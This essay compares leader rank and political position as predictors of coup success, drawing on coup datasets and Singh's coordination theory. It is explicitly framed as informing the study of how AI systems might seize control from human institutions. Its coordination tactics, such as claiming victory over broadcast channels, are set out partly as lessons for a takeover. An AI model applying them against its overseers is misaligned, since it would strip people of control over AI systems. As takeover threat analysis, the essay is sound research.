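# Rank and planning as predictors of coup success, and what they imply for AI takeover

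## What counts as a coup, and what rank and planning mean

A coup d'état is an attempt by people inside a state, most often soldiers, to remove its chief executive illegally. There have been roughly 500 since 1950, and about half succeeded. Some of the leaders were generals who already ran the armed forces, and others were captains or sergeants unknown outside their barracks. Scholars disagree about why some coups succeed and others fail, including how much depends on who the plotters are and how much on what they do. One question is whether a general with a poor plan has better odds than a captain with a good one.

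In an AI takeover, AI systems take control from the humans and institutions that now hold it. An AI could attempt this from a trusted position inside institutions, or from outside with little more than a good plan, so people who study AI takeover ask whether rank or planning matters more to a coup's success. If rank matters more, the authority that institutions give AI systems is a bigger worry than how well those systems can plot, and the reverse is true if planning matters more.

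### Coups and the events that resemble them

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. They based this definition on a comparison of 14 earlier studies, which mostly agreed on the target of a coup but disagreed considerably about who could carry one out.

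A coup must target the chief executive. When a handful of Nepalese police revolted against their officers over bad food rations, nobody challenged the prime minister, so Powell and Thyne call the event a mutiny. Military pressure forced the whole cabinet of Argentina's President Frondizi to resign in 1959, but Frondizi stayed in office, and they leave that case out too.

The perpetrators of a coup must come from within the state. This separates a coup from a foreign invasion, and from a revolution or civil war, in which large parts of the population act without any tie to the government. The Tanzanian army brought about Idi Amin's fall in 1979, so it was not a coup. Mosaddeq's overthrow in Iran in 1953 counts because Iranians carried it out, although the CIA helped. Civilians in government can also attempt a coup, as Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia did in 1962, when he failed to win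 support throughout the military. Powell and Thyne include such cases because civilians often start a coup alone and the army decides later whether it will succeed, so a list restricted to soldiers would probably overstate how often coups succeed.

An attempt must be illegal to count as a coup, but it need not involve any deaths, and most coups don't. When a Thai general bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008, it was not a coup, because the law allowed that kind of political pressure. When a ruler seizes extra powers, political scientists call it an *autogolpe*, or self-coup. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their candidate list because a sitting leader cannot unseat himself. Khaled el-Azm of Syria, for example, took office in 1962 through a vote of confidence and then dissolved parliament and ruled by decree.

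Finally, the attempt must be overt. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, but no one had moved against the government, and no one can know whether the officers would have. Governments also have reasons to invent plots, such as to justify emergency rule or a purge. Powell and Thyne therefore exclude all plots and rumours. They rejected about 810 of the 1,259 candidate events that they had to check one by one, including 167 with no overt attempt to take power, 153 that were insurgent fighting and 43 that were popular protests.

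It can be hard to tell a mutiny from a coup while events are fresh. Niger had an example of each within about a year and a half. In 2025 soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over living conditions and short supplies, the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou writes in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling junta across the capital for several hours. The junta again called it a mutiny, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Angriffe im Niger* (2026), although its own defence ministry said the rebels had attacked the presidential palace. Powell and Thyne's data page tentatively lists the event as a coup attempt, which seems right if the palace was a target.

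The Center for Systemic Peace, whose definition Pew Research Center quotes, also excludes revolutions, civil wars and foreign interventions, but it requires a substantial change in both the leadership and the policies of the old regime. Whether an event counts as a coup therefore depends partly on what the winners do afterwards. Powell and Thyne's definition avoids this and is better suited to studying the odds of success, because failed attempts have to be counted too.

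### What counts as success, and how often it happens

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet hardliners who deposed Gorbachev in August 1991 failed by this definition because they kept him out for only three days. The coup attempt in Benin on 7 December 2025 also failed. Armed men announced on state television that they had suspended the constitution and taken control, but the government had regained full control a day later, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*

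Powell and Thyne concede that one week is somewhat arbitrary. They rejected a rival test, whether the conspirators install a government of their own choosing, because it assumes that plotters want to govern. The officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 held elections but barred members of the military from standing. Judging coup leaders by their aims would also require knowing those aims, and nearly all of them claim to be acting for democracy and freedom. Counting days is cruder, but anyone can check the count. Almost all of the 14 earlier studies separate success from failure in a similar way. A coup can pass the seven-day test even if the new rulers govern badly or fall within the year.

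The 2011 dataset contains 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded by the seven-day test. This is the base rate for judging any claim about generals or captains. Excluding Europe, which had only 12 attempts, the rate varies only moderately by region, from 45.8% in the Middle East to 55.9% in Asia. Single countries differ far more. The online paper *coups and regimes*, which uses a later edition of the same data, lists 9 successes in 13 attempts for Haiti and none in 13 for Venezuela. The rate has also changed over time, with 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeding.

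The exact number of coup attempts since 1950 is uncertain. *coups and regimes* counts 491 from 1950 to 2023, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded. VOA's *By The Numbers* gives 492 for a period ending in early October 2023, so the editions of the data evidently differ by an event or so. The most recent dated figure, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), is "more than 490". Since 2023 there have been takeovers in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed attempts in Benin and Niger. If all four meet the definition, the total would be about 495, plus any attempts elsewhere. The share of successes has hardly changed since then. Powell and Thyne have announced substantial revisions for the weeks after August 2026, so any exact total would soon be out of date.

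A broader count shows how much that share depends on the definition. The latest version of the *Coup d'État Project*, from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt. The success rate is 54% if the conspiracies are excluded and 41% if they are included.

So the success rate of "about half" covers only coups that someone launched. Attempts are rare. In more than 12,000 country-years, *coups and regimes* counts 491, or about 4%. Officers who expected to lose mostly stayed in barracks, and the base rate does not measure what their chances would have been.

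### Rank, and who commands what

An officer's rank is their formal grade in the army's hierarchy, which narrows toward the top. Studies of coups usually group ranks as junior, mid-ranking and senior. The sizes below are typical but vary from army to army.

| Grade | Ranks | Usual command |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | Lieutenant, captain | A platoon of about 30 to 40 soldiers, or a company of 100 to 200 |
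| Mid-ranking | Major, lieutenant colonel, colonel | A battalion of several hundred, or a regiment or brigade of a few thousand |
| Senior | The various grades of general | A division, a region or the whole army, through the officers below |

Sergeants rank below all of these. They are not commissioned officers and typically lead about ten soldiers. They sometimes lead coups, and those coups count as junior. Some small armies have no generals, so a colonel holds the highest rank and counts as senior.

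The right-hand column matters more to a plotter than the titles do. A general may formally command ten thousand soldiers but have none of them near him. To seize a radio station, he must tell a colonel, who tells a captain, who tells the troops, and any of them can refuse, stall or telephone the president. A captain's hundred soldiers know him and will probably follow him, but no one else in the army has to obey him. Colonels and majors fall in between, with enough troops to take several buildings and a post close enough to lead them in person.

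Even a general has authority over subordinates only as long as they accept it. In 2025, mutineers at Termit detained the senior officers who had flown in to negotiate with them.

Researchers can find a coup leader's rank fairly easily because newspapers report it. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2023) sorts the leaders of 474 coups from 1950 to 2020 into civilians and junior, mid-ranking and senior officers. High-ranking officers are the largest group, but mid- and low-ranking soldiers make up a substantial share.

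### Position is not the same as rank

A plotter's position is what his post provides, including authority to give orders, control of channels, access to the ruler and the expectation that others will comply. It can differ from his rank. A general who runs a military academy in a provincial town outranks a colonel who sits on a ruling junta, but the colonel sees the head of state every week, hears which units are restless, can have an announcement read on state television, and gives instructions that ministers carry out without asking why. If the two men started rival coups, rank alone would be a bad guide to the result.

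High rank and command of troops near the president often go together, so their effects are hard to separate in the data. General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who overthrew Niger's elected president Mohamed Bazoum in 2023, also commanded Bazoum's Presidential Guard. A table of coup leaders by rank would group him with generals who had no troops near a palace. If senior officers in such a table succeed more often, posts like his may explain part of the difference.

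### Planning, execution and the missing measure

Planning quality means how good a plot was before launch, judged without knowing the result. It depends, for example, on which units the plotters had recruited, whether they had chosen a moment when the ruler was within reach, and what they meant to do if a garrison outside the capital stayed loyal. Execution means how well they carried out the plan on the day. A sound plan can still fail because a convoy takes the wrong road, and luck, such as the president being abroad, can save a careless one.

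The clause about not knowing the result is the hardest to apply. In Benin, the plotters reached the television station and broadcast their announcement, but they lost within a day. They may have had no plan for dealing with the loyal units, which would be a fault in planning, or they may have had one that went wrong, which would be a fault in execution. The failure alone doesn't show which. An observer who calls the plan poor because the coup failed is assuming the link between planning and success that he was meant to test.

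No dataset found so far scores planning quality. Powell and Thyne's country list marks each attempt as 2 if it succeeded or 1 if it failed. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre code who led each coup. The Cline Center's (2020) description of an earlier release of its data lists the outcome, the type of actor who started the coup and the fate of the deposed leader, but does not mention planning.

The quality of a coup plan is hard to score because plotters work in secret. Much of what anyone learns about their plans comes out later, from a trial if they lose or from their own memoirs if they win, and neither source is neutral. Two researchers reading the same file would also have to reach roughly the same score. The Cline Center has already dropped some variables from its data because its coders did not agree on them often enough, and agreement on the quality of a secret plan would be harder to reach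 than on most variables. For now, anyone who wants to compare planning with rank has to rely on case histories, or on traces that a plan leaves behind, such as the timing of an attempt or the number of units that joined in the first hours. Those traces are imperfect measures of planning, because a general's name may bring out units that a captain would have had to recruit one at a time.

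## How often coups succeed, by who leads them

Several research teams have recorded who led each coup, a detail the standard lists had left out. *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises* (Eschenauer-Engler, 2023) illustrates the omission with two coups from 1969. In Libya, Muammar al-Gaddafi, a little-known army captain, overthrew the king. In Brazil, the three chiefs of the armed forces pushed aside an ailing president. A plain count records both simply as successful military coups.

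### Three sets of figures

The Coup Leaders dataset covers 474 coups, taken from Powell and Thyne's list with a few changes. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, who compiled it, define a coup's leaders as the people visibly in charge on the day, for example those who announced the takeover on the radio, ordered the president's arrest or led troops to a key building. They group coups led by several soldiers according to the highest rank among them. They identified the leaders of 452 of the 474 coups.

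The Coup Agency and Mechanisms (CAM) dataset instead sorts officers who led coups by whether they already belonged to the political elite. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) defines "elite officers" as defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the army, navy, air force or republican guard, and members of ruling juntas. Everyone else in uniform is a "combat officer", including generals who hold no such post.

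The political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled the third dataset for his book *Seizing Power* (2014). His top, middle and bottom levels roughly match the senior, mid-ranking and junior grades. Orbach's 2017 book review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, reports Singh's finding that the chance of success rises with the ringleaders' rank.

| Dataset | Leaders | Share of coups | Success rate |
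|---|---|---|---|
| Coup Leaders, 1950–2020 (452 coups with known leaders) | Senior officers | 46% | Roughly 58–69% (see below) |
| | Mid-ranking and junior officers | 33% and 14% | 36% |
| | Civilians | 8% | About half |
| CAM, 1950–2017 (477 coups) | Elite officers | 40% | 76.4% |
| | Combat officers | 60% | 29% |
| Singh, 1950–2000 (471 coups, 238 successful) | Top | 33% | Highest |
| | Middle and bottom | 42% | Lower, and lowest at the bottom |
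| | Not assigned to a level | 25% | – |

The range for senior officers in the first row comes from subtraction. About 235 of the 474 coups succeeded. Lower-ranking officers led about 76 of those and civilians led 17 or 18, which leaves around 140 successes for some 206 senior-officer coups. A few of these successes may belong to the 22 coups whose leaders nobody could identify. The senior success rate is about 69% if none of those 22 coups succeeded and about 58% if all of them did. The higher figure is more plausible, because the leaders of successful coups usually become known.

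In all three datasets, coups from the top succeed more often. The gap is widest in CAM, where elite officers succeeded in 146 of 191 attempts (76%) and combat officers in 83 of 286 (29%). With samples of that size, a difference of 47 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

CAM's two rates also explain much of the regional difference in how often coups succeed. Combat officers led 66% of coup attempts in sub-Saharan Africa but only 45% in Asia. If elite and combat officers had succeeded at their worldwide rates in both regions, 45% of African coups and 55% of Asian ones would have succeeded, close to the actual figures of 46% and 56%. Asian plotters seem to have done better mainly because more of them were already close to power.

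These are raw rates, so they don't show whether a leader's standing causes the success. One reason is that the groups attack different targets. More than half of the senior-officer coups in Coup Leaders took place under military regimes, where generals were removing other generals. Only about a quarter of junior-officer coups did, and most of the rest were aimed at civilian dictatorships.

### Rank may stand in for political position

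The gap in success rates is 47 points in CAM, which sorts officers by their place in the political elite, and between 22 and 33 points in Coup Leaders, which sorts them by rank. One explanation is that success is correlated with political position, and rank predicts success only because most insiders are generals.

The coups that the two datasets classify differently offer a way to check this. Eschenauer-Engler finds 51 coups that CAM assigns to combat officers although they were led by generals, or their equivalents, with no place in the political elite. If rank helped by itself, these generals should have raised the success rate of CAM's combat officers above that of the mid-ranking and junior officers in Coup Leaders, who include no generals. But the combat officers succeeded less often, 29% of the time against 36%. Generals outside the political elite seem to have done no better than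 colonels and captains.

The comparison is rough because CAM leaves out 34 of Powell and Thyne's coups, adds 37 others, and requires the winners to hold power for ten days instead of seven. Its combat group probably also includes some of the coups that Coup Leaders could not attribute to anyone, most of which will have failed. These differences could explain much of the seven-point gap. They are less likely to hide a large advantage for generals, but we would need the success rate of those 51 coups to be sure.

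The datasets disagree because a coup leader's rank doesn't always match his political position, as two coups in Egypt show. In 1952, Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser, General Muhammad Naguib and a group of young officers overthrew the monarchy. In 1954 Nasser, still a colonel, pushed Naguib aside. Albrecht and colleagues classify the 1952 coup as a combat-officer coup despite Naguib's rank, because Nasser led it from outside the political elite. They classify the 1954 coup as an elite-officer coup despite Nasser's rank, because by then he sat on the junta.

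Such mismatches are common. Albrecht and colleagues compared their coding with coup researcher Erica De Bruin's, which uses rank alone. Forty-nine of their combat-officer coups had a general among the plotters, and 40 of their elite-officer coups had none. They add that many developing countries have promoted officers so freely that the rank of general is no longer a good indicator of a person's influence.

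CAM's elite officers include the heads of the armed services and of the republican guard, who command many troops and also have access to the ruler. The 76.4% is therefore the success rate for plotters in high posts, and it doesn't separate the effect of political access from the effect of commanding troops.

### Who gets recorded as the leader

A dataset that sorts coup leaders by title will put the top colonel of an army without generals in the same group as a colonel with five generals above him. Eschenauer-Engler describes a check of 93 coups for this problem, which moved 25 of them from the middle group to the senior one. Algeria promoted its first generals only in 1984, so its 1965 coup counts as senior. The 1976 coup against Burundi's president also counts as senior because, although he had made himself a general, a lieutenant colonel ran the army.

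The correction affects only about 5% of the coups, but many of the 25 were victories by army chiefs, so it changes the success rates more than that share suggests. Colonel Soglo took over in Benin (then Dahomey) in 1963, Colonel Bokassa in the Central African Republic at the turn of 1966, and Lieutenant Colonel Kountché in Niger in 1974, all while serving as chief of staff. Counting by title would credit their wins to the middle ranks and make the advantage of senior officers look smaller than it was.

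Figureheads bias the numbers in the opposite direction. Officers of modest rank who win sometimes make a more senior man president, and datasets may then list him as the coup's leader. Major Kouandété and Captain Kérékou carried out Benin's coup of 1967, but the Center for Systemic Peace lists Alphonse Alley, who became president afterwards. The rule in its codebook is to list the new head of government when the leader of a successful coup is unclear. A failed coup produces no new head of government, so this rule can add senior leaders only to the successes. Ghana had a similar case in 1966, when a colonel and a major overthrew the government and handed power to a retired general.

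Eschenauer-Engler and Herre avoid the most obvious version of this mistake by coding who acted on the day of the coup. They code Egypt in 1952 as a mid-ranking coup, ignoring Naguib's rank. A subtler version may remain. A general may join a coup only once it is clearly winning, then appear on television with the captains who started it. Under a rule that takes the highest visible rank, his appearance could turn a junior coup into a senior one. This would happen only in coups that were already succeeding. Nobody has measured how often it does.

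Singh's data have a larger gap. He assigns no level to 118 of his 471 coups, either because nobody could identify the leaders or because officers from several levels led them together. A general who plots with a few captains has both authority and troops, but the data can't show whether such plots succeed more often than those of generals alone. Albrecht and colleagues admit that their two categories can't show this either.

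Orbach objects to Singh's choice of period. Starting in 1950 excludes the Kapp Putsch in Germany in 1920, the officers' revolt in Tokyo in February 1936 and the plot against Hitler in July 1944, and leaves mostly African and Latin American cases. The same objection applies to Coup Leaders and CAM. In Tokyo, lieutenants and captains with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre but lost within four days, as one would expect from the later figures. But generals took part in both German attempts, which also failed. Three cases can't overturn a pattern based on hundreds, but that pattern comes from coups after 1950 and may not hold for other periods.

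### Civilian-led coups

About half of the 35 civilian-led coups in Coup Leaders succeeded, compared with 36% of those led by mid-ranking and junior officers. Success therefore does not simply rise with military rank, because civilians, who have no rank and no soldiers, would then do worst.

The sample is small. Seventeen or eighteen successes in 35 attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so civilians may do no better than captains, or they may do as well as generals.

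The civilian group is also very mixed. Eschenauer-Engler counts a coup as civilian when none of its leaders was a serving soldier, so the group includes coups led by retired and exiled generals. It also includes the 1995 coup in Qatar, where Crown Prince Hamad bin Khalifa al-Thani, the second most powerful person in the state, took power from his father, the emir. In Fiji in 2000, the leader was George Speight, a businessman who held no public office. He and a group of armed civilians took the government hostage in parliament, and he ended up in prison.

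Most of the civilian leaders were probably state insiders like the crown prince rather than outsiders like Speight, since Powell and Thyne's definition requires the perpetrators to come from the military or the state. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 35 by the offices they held, so it's unclear whether the ministers and princes succeeded while the others failed.

Coup Leaders doesn't count some apparently civilian coups as civilian because an officer backed them. For the 1960 coup in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Center for Systemic Peace's data list President Kasavubu as the sole leader, but Coup Leaders classifies it as a senior-officer coup because the army's chief of staff, Colonel Joseph Mobutu, was crucial to it. If an alliance with an army chief moves a civilian out of the civilian category, the 35 coups that remain are the ones in which civilians had the least open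 military help. Their success rate of about half is therefore surprising, and it suggests that a high position in the state can make up for having no military rank. CAM has no data on civilian coups because it covers only coups by the military.

### Did colonels stop launching coups?

Two of the datasets seem to contradict each other about recent decades. In the Coup Leaders data, senior officers have kept attempting at least one coup a year, while junior officers virtually stopped in the 1980s and mid-ranking officers in the late 1990s. In CAM, combat officers led 36 of the 54 attempts since 2000 (67%), compared with 60% over the whole period.

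Much of the conflict comes from how the two datasets classify officers. One counts a general with no political post as a senior officer, while the other counts him as a combat officer. They also differ in this way on a colonel at the top of an army without generals who is outside the ruling group. If officers like these led a growing share of coups, senior officers could become more prominent in one dataset while combat officers became more prominent in the other.

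The two claims are also about different quantities. Coup Leaders describes the number of coups each year, which fell for everyone, while CAM describes each group's share of the attempts. Combat officers could make up two thirds of the attempts after 2000 even with only two coups a year.

Even so, "virtually disappeared" is too strong. Eschenauer-Engler's own codebook lists mid-ranking coups in Mauritania and São Tomé in 2003, in Niger and Madagascar in 2010, and in Mali in 2012. The one in Niger succeeded. Captain Amadou Sanogo also overthrew Mali's president in March 2012. Coups by officers below the rank of general had become rare but had not ended, and there have been a good many more since 2020.

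### Coups since 2020

CAM's published data stop in 2017 and Coup Leaders stops in 2020, just as coups became more frequent again. The table below lists the main attempts since then, with each leader's rank and post at the time.

| Attempt | Leader and rank | Post | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2020 | Colonel Assimi Goïta | Special forces commander | Succeeded |
| Myanmar, February 2021 | Senior General Min Aung Hlaing | Commander-in-chief | Succeeded |
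| Niger, March 2021 | Captain Sani Gourouza | Air force officer | Failed |
| Mali, May 2021 | Colonel Assimi Goïta | Vice-president of the transition | Succeeded |
| Guinea, September 2021 | Colonel Mamady Doumbouya | Special forces commander | Succeeded |
| Sudan, September 2021 | Major General Abdel-Baqi Bakrawi | Armoured corps officer | Failed |
| Sudan, October 2021 | General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan | Head of the army and of the ruling council | Succeeded |
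| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba | Regional commander | Succeeded |
| Burkina Faso, September 2022 | Captain Ibrahim Traoré | Artillery commander | Succeeded |
| Niger, July 2023 | General Abdourahamane Tchiani | Presidential Guard commander | Succeeded |
| Gabon, August 2023 | General Brice Oligui Nguema | Republican Guard commander | Succeeded |
| Bolivia, June 2024 | General Juan José Zúñiga | Army commander, about to lose his post | Failed |
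| Madagascar, October 2025 | Colonel Michael Randrianirina | Officer in CAPSAT, an army personnel and logistics corps | Succeeded |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | General Horta N'Tam and other senior officers | Army chief of staff | Succeeded |
| Benin, December 2025 | Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri | Unclear | Failed |
| Niger, August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Failed |

Eleven of these 16 attempts succeeded, well above the long-run rate of about half. Part of the difference comes from leaving out three failed attacks that are hard to classify. Armed men attacked the government palace in Guinea-Bissau in February 2022, an army barracks in São Tomé in November 2022, and barracks and a prison in Sierra Leone in November 2023. The three governments called these attacks coup attempts, but who was behind them is still in dispute. Including them would bring the count to 11 successes in 19.

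Rank was a weak predictor of success in this period. Excluding Niger in 2026, senior officers succeeded in five of seven attempts, mid-ranking officers in five of six, and junior officers in one of two. In Burkina Faso, a lieutenant colonel removed the elected president in January 2022, and a captain removed the lieutenant colonel that September.

CAM's distinction holds up a little better. Seven of the leaders meet its definition of an elite officer: Min Aung Hlaing, Goïta in 2021, Burhan, Tchiani, Oligui Nguema, Zúñiga and N'Tam. Six of those seven succeeded, compared with five of the other eight. The sample is too small to prove anything, and one could argue that a special forces commander belongs among the elite too, but the difference is in the same direction as it was before 2017.

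Goïta's two coups follow the same pattern as Nasser's. At the time of the first, in August 2020, he was a colonel who commanded special forces and held no political office. Nine months later, still a colonel but now also vice-president, he had the interim president and prime minister arrested. A table of ranks would list a colonel as the leader of both coups and omit the political office he had gained in between.

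Zúñiga is the only insider whose coup failed. He already knew he would lose his command when he brought troops and armoured vehicles to the presidential palace in La Paz. That afternoon, President Luis Arce swore in a new army commander, so Zúñiga was still a general but no longer held his post. The new commander ordered the soldiers back to barracks, and they went.

It is hard to say who led the coup in Guinea-Bissau. A brigadier general who headed the president's military household announced the takeover, and N'Tam was sworn in as head of state the next day. Both were generals, so the coup counts as senior either way. If a major had read the announcement, researchers would have faced the same choice as in Benin in 1967. Some critics, including former Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan, also doubted that it was a real coup, because the president lost office just before election results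 were due.

Madagascar's coup came after weeks of street protests, which seem to help plotters of any rank. Koehler and Albrecht (2019), in *Revolutions and the Military*, studied 77 mass uprisings against undemocratic rulers since 1945. The military launched coups during 22 of them, and all 22 succeeded. Koehler and Albrecht attribute most of these coups to the military leadership, but their list includes El Salvador in 1979 and Mali in 1991, which Coup Leaders attributes to mid-ranking officers. Randrianirina, a colonel, also took power after mass protests. Uprisings don't explain the general advantage of elite officers, though. Removing 22 successful coups from CAM's elite group would lower its success rate only from 76% to 73%.

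### Guards and special forces

Goïta in 2020, Doumbouya, Tchiani and Oligui Nguema each commanded special forces or the troops who protected the president, and all four coups succeeded. Two of the leaders were colonels and two were generals, so the unit a coup leader commands may predict success better than rank or political standing.

The evidence that commanding a special unit makes a coup more likely to succeed is thin so far. All four coups led by special-unit commanders succeeded, but 11 of the 15 coups with known leaders succeeded overall, so any four picked at random would all be successes about one time in four. If Tigri, whose coup failed, also turns out to have commanded a special unit, the record would be four out of five. Damiba and Traoré succeeded from ordinary commands, Damiba of a military region and Traoré of an artillery unit.

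An earlier case from Burkina Faso also counts against the idea. In September 2015, soldiers of the presidential guard under General Gilbert Diendéré seized the interim president and prime minister during a cabinet meeting. Diendéré had high rank and connections from decades beside the previous ruler, and he commanded the country's best-equipped unit. Regular army units marched on the capital, and he gave up within about a week.

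None of the three datasets can test the question properly. Singh and Coup Leaders record rank, and CAM places the head of a republican guard in the same category as a defence minister with no troops of his own. Albrecht and colleagues plan to add each plotter's branch of the military and the resources the plotters used. Researchers could then compare guard commanders with other members of the elite, and special forces colonels with colonels who run supply depots.

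## The case that position decides

Coups from the top may succeed more often because other officers believe a senior man who announces that he has won. Singh builds a theory of coups on this idea in *Seizing Power*. Most officers are uninvolved when a coup begins, and its outcome depends on which side they then take. They take the side they expect to win, so a plotter who can make his victory look certain will usually win. Singh based the theory on his worldwide dataset and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants.

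### Why officers back the expected winner

A colonel who commands a battalion some way from the capital might hear at dawn that someone has seized the presidential palace, in a plot he knew nothing about. If he backs the losing side, he may lose his career, his freedom or his life. If the army splits, his soldiers will have to fight other soldiers, and civil war may follow. Beth Rabinowitz reports in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that officers told Singh they were unwilling to sacrifice their men to a lost cause or to fire on their own army.

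Both dangers push the colonel toward the side that most other commanders will take, because that side will probably win, and with little fighting. But the other commanders are waiting to see what he will do. Game theorists call this a coordination game. In Singh's definition, quoted by Good Authority, each person has a reason to do what others are doing, and so acts on a guess about what they will do. Drivers do the same when they all keep to one side of the road.

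Singh uses a version traditionally called the "battle of the sexes". A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a concert and the other a football match. Each would rather attend the wrong event together than the right one alone. Similarly, one officer may prefer the president and another the plotters, but both care more about keeping the army united. The game has two stable outcomes, because no officer gains by breaking ranks once the whole army has either accepted or rejected the coup. The officers' expectations, rather than their preferences, determine which outcome they reach.

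Older writers such as Edward Luttwak saw a coup as a kind of battle that the more competent side wins. His handbook *Coup d'État* therefore emphasises secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactics. Singh replies, in Orbach's summary, that both sides want to rule the country without ruining it, so they hold back from heavy force and usually surrender or flee when they start to lose. This would explain why most coups kill few people. But the low death toll is also consistent with the battle view, because a weaker force that can see it is beaten will also surrender without a fight.

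Most of the officers whom Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They said they had thought about their own interests and their duty to their soldiers, and had picked the likelier winner. This counts against the view that a coup is like an election in which only powerful people vote. On that view, plotters win by having a cause that other officers share. A historian of Nazi Germany once told Orbach that the July 1944 plot was the country's last ballot, in which only the generals took part and almost all of them chose Hitler. Singh's interviews are good evidence but not conclusive, because an officer looking back may not want to admit that he liked a discredited junta.

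Civilian opinion seems to matter even less. The reviewer for Good Authority once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because polls showed that most people there rejected military rule. After an exchange with Singh, the reviewer conceded that such polls are a poor guide to how people will respond to a coup.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Singh. A commander outside the plot gains 1 if he backs the winner and loses 4 if he backs the loser.

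| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins the coup | +1 | −4 |
| He stays loyal | −4 | +1 |

If the coup's chance of success is *p*, joining is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, or 5*p* − 4. Staying loyal is worth (1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 1 − 5*p*. Joining is better when 5*p* − 4 > 1 − 5*p*, which means *p* is above 0.5. A neutral commander therefore joins any coup he thinks is more likely to succeed than fail.

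Suppose he likes the plotters, so that siding with them is worth an extra 1 to him whether they win or lose. Joining is now worth 5*p* − 3, and the chance of success he needs before he joins falls only to 0.4. He would still refuse to join a coup he favoured if he thought it had a 35% chance of success. If backing the loser were worth −9 to him instead of −4, the same liking would lower the chance he needs only to 0.45. An officer's politics therefore affect his choice less when backing the loser is more dangerous.

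Before anyone makes an announcement, the commander gives the coup a 0.3 chance of success, or odds of 3 to 7. Then he hears one of the plotters claim on the radio to be in control. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, he should multiply his odds by how many times more likely the plotter is to make this claim if it is true than if it is false.

| Who makes the claim | How many times likelier if true | New odds | New chance | Neutral commander |
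|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general | 6 | 18 to 7 | 0.72 | Joins |
| A captain | 1.5 | 4.5 to 7 | 0.39 | Stays loyal |

The army followed the general but not the captain, though both used the same words. Even a commander who likes the captain's cause, and whose threshold for joining is 0.4, stays out.

The two ratios differ because a general has more to lose from a false claim than a captain does, and he knows more. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh says that when a general appears in public and declares himself in charge, people assume he would do so only if he believed he could succeed. Before the announcement, he could still have kept his post and his pension. He has probably also spoken to the other generals. A captain whose men have already started shooting has nothing left to lose by claiming victory, and he can't know what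 garrisons on the other side of the country are doing.

The example also shows how a claim can be self-fulfilling, so that a moderate difference in credibility leads to a large difference in results. If every commander reasons like this one, they all join the general and stay away from the captain. The general's real chance then rises well above 0.72, and the captain's falls well below 0.39.

A high position is not always enough. If the commander had started at 0.1, the general's claim would have raised the chance only to 0.4, which is too low to win over anyone neutral. Singh argues that a record of failed coups lowers expectations in this way, and he finds that coups do worse in countries where earlier ones failed. In The Strategy Bridge, Rabinowitz doubts this explanation, arguing that officers who respect a new coup leader can easily blame earlier failures on the plotters' incompetence.

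### How plotters make a fact

Singh calls the plotters' task "making a fact". Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book, also titled *Seizing Power*, describes this as a bluff in which the plotters persuade senior officers that most of the army has already joined them. No such majority exists yet, but the officers create one when they act on that belief.

How commanders hear the news of a coup matters as much as the news itself. Suppose a general telephones ten commanders separately and tells each that the coup has succeeded. All ten may believe him and still hesitate, because none knows what the others have heard. If he announces it on national radio instead, all ten hear it together and each knows that the rest are listening. The news becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Singh took this idea largely from the political scientist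 Michael Chwe, according to Good Authority. He told On the Media that he was unsure how much social media would change coups because, in his view, Twitter spreads information very well but privately, while a coup depends on reaching everyone at once.

Writers on coups have always advised plotters to seize the radio station, but Orbach considers Singh's advice on what to say there original. Singh advises plotters to announce that they have already won and that everyone who matters has joined them, rather than explain why their cause is just. Hugo Chávez had wide support when he tried to overthrow Venezuela's president in 1992, but Singh blames his failure on a garbled message.

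Other actions work as announcements too. Singh told On the Media that a parliament building has almost no tactical value, but plotters who raise their flag over it show the whole country who is in charge. Strong plotters take power quickly and almost silently, so an officer who hears heavy firing in the capital may conclude that the plotters are weak and need force to make up for it.

The government can use the same methods. When soldiers attempted a coup in Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in his military uniform to oppose them. Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup. In Thailand in March 1977, plotters announced on the radio that they had taken over and ordered army units to stay in their barracks. Members of the ruling junta then went on air to show they were still in charge, and the coup collapsed within hours. Eschenauer-Engler cites the Thai case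 to show that seizing one station is not enough, because plotters have to control what the public hears until the coup is over.

### What plotters at each level can do

Of all plotters, generals can most easily make others believe that they have won. They meet regularly as part of their work, so a plotter can sound out his colleagues without arousing suspicion, and everyone in the room can see who agrees. Once they agree, they send orders down the usual chain of command. A battalion commander who receives a familiar kind of order from his usual superior may never have to decide whether he supports a coup.

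Colonels and majors can't give orders to other units, but they can seize a broadcasting station and use it to address the rest of the army. Junior officers and enlisted soldiers are little known outside their barracks, so they have to break the hierarchy by force, for example by capturing or killing senior officers, before anyone will listen to them.

Singh illustrates these methods with seven cases from Ghana.

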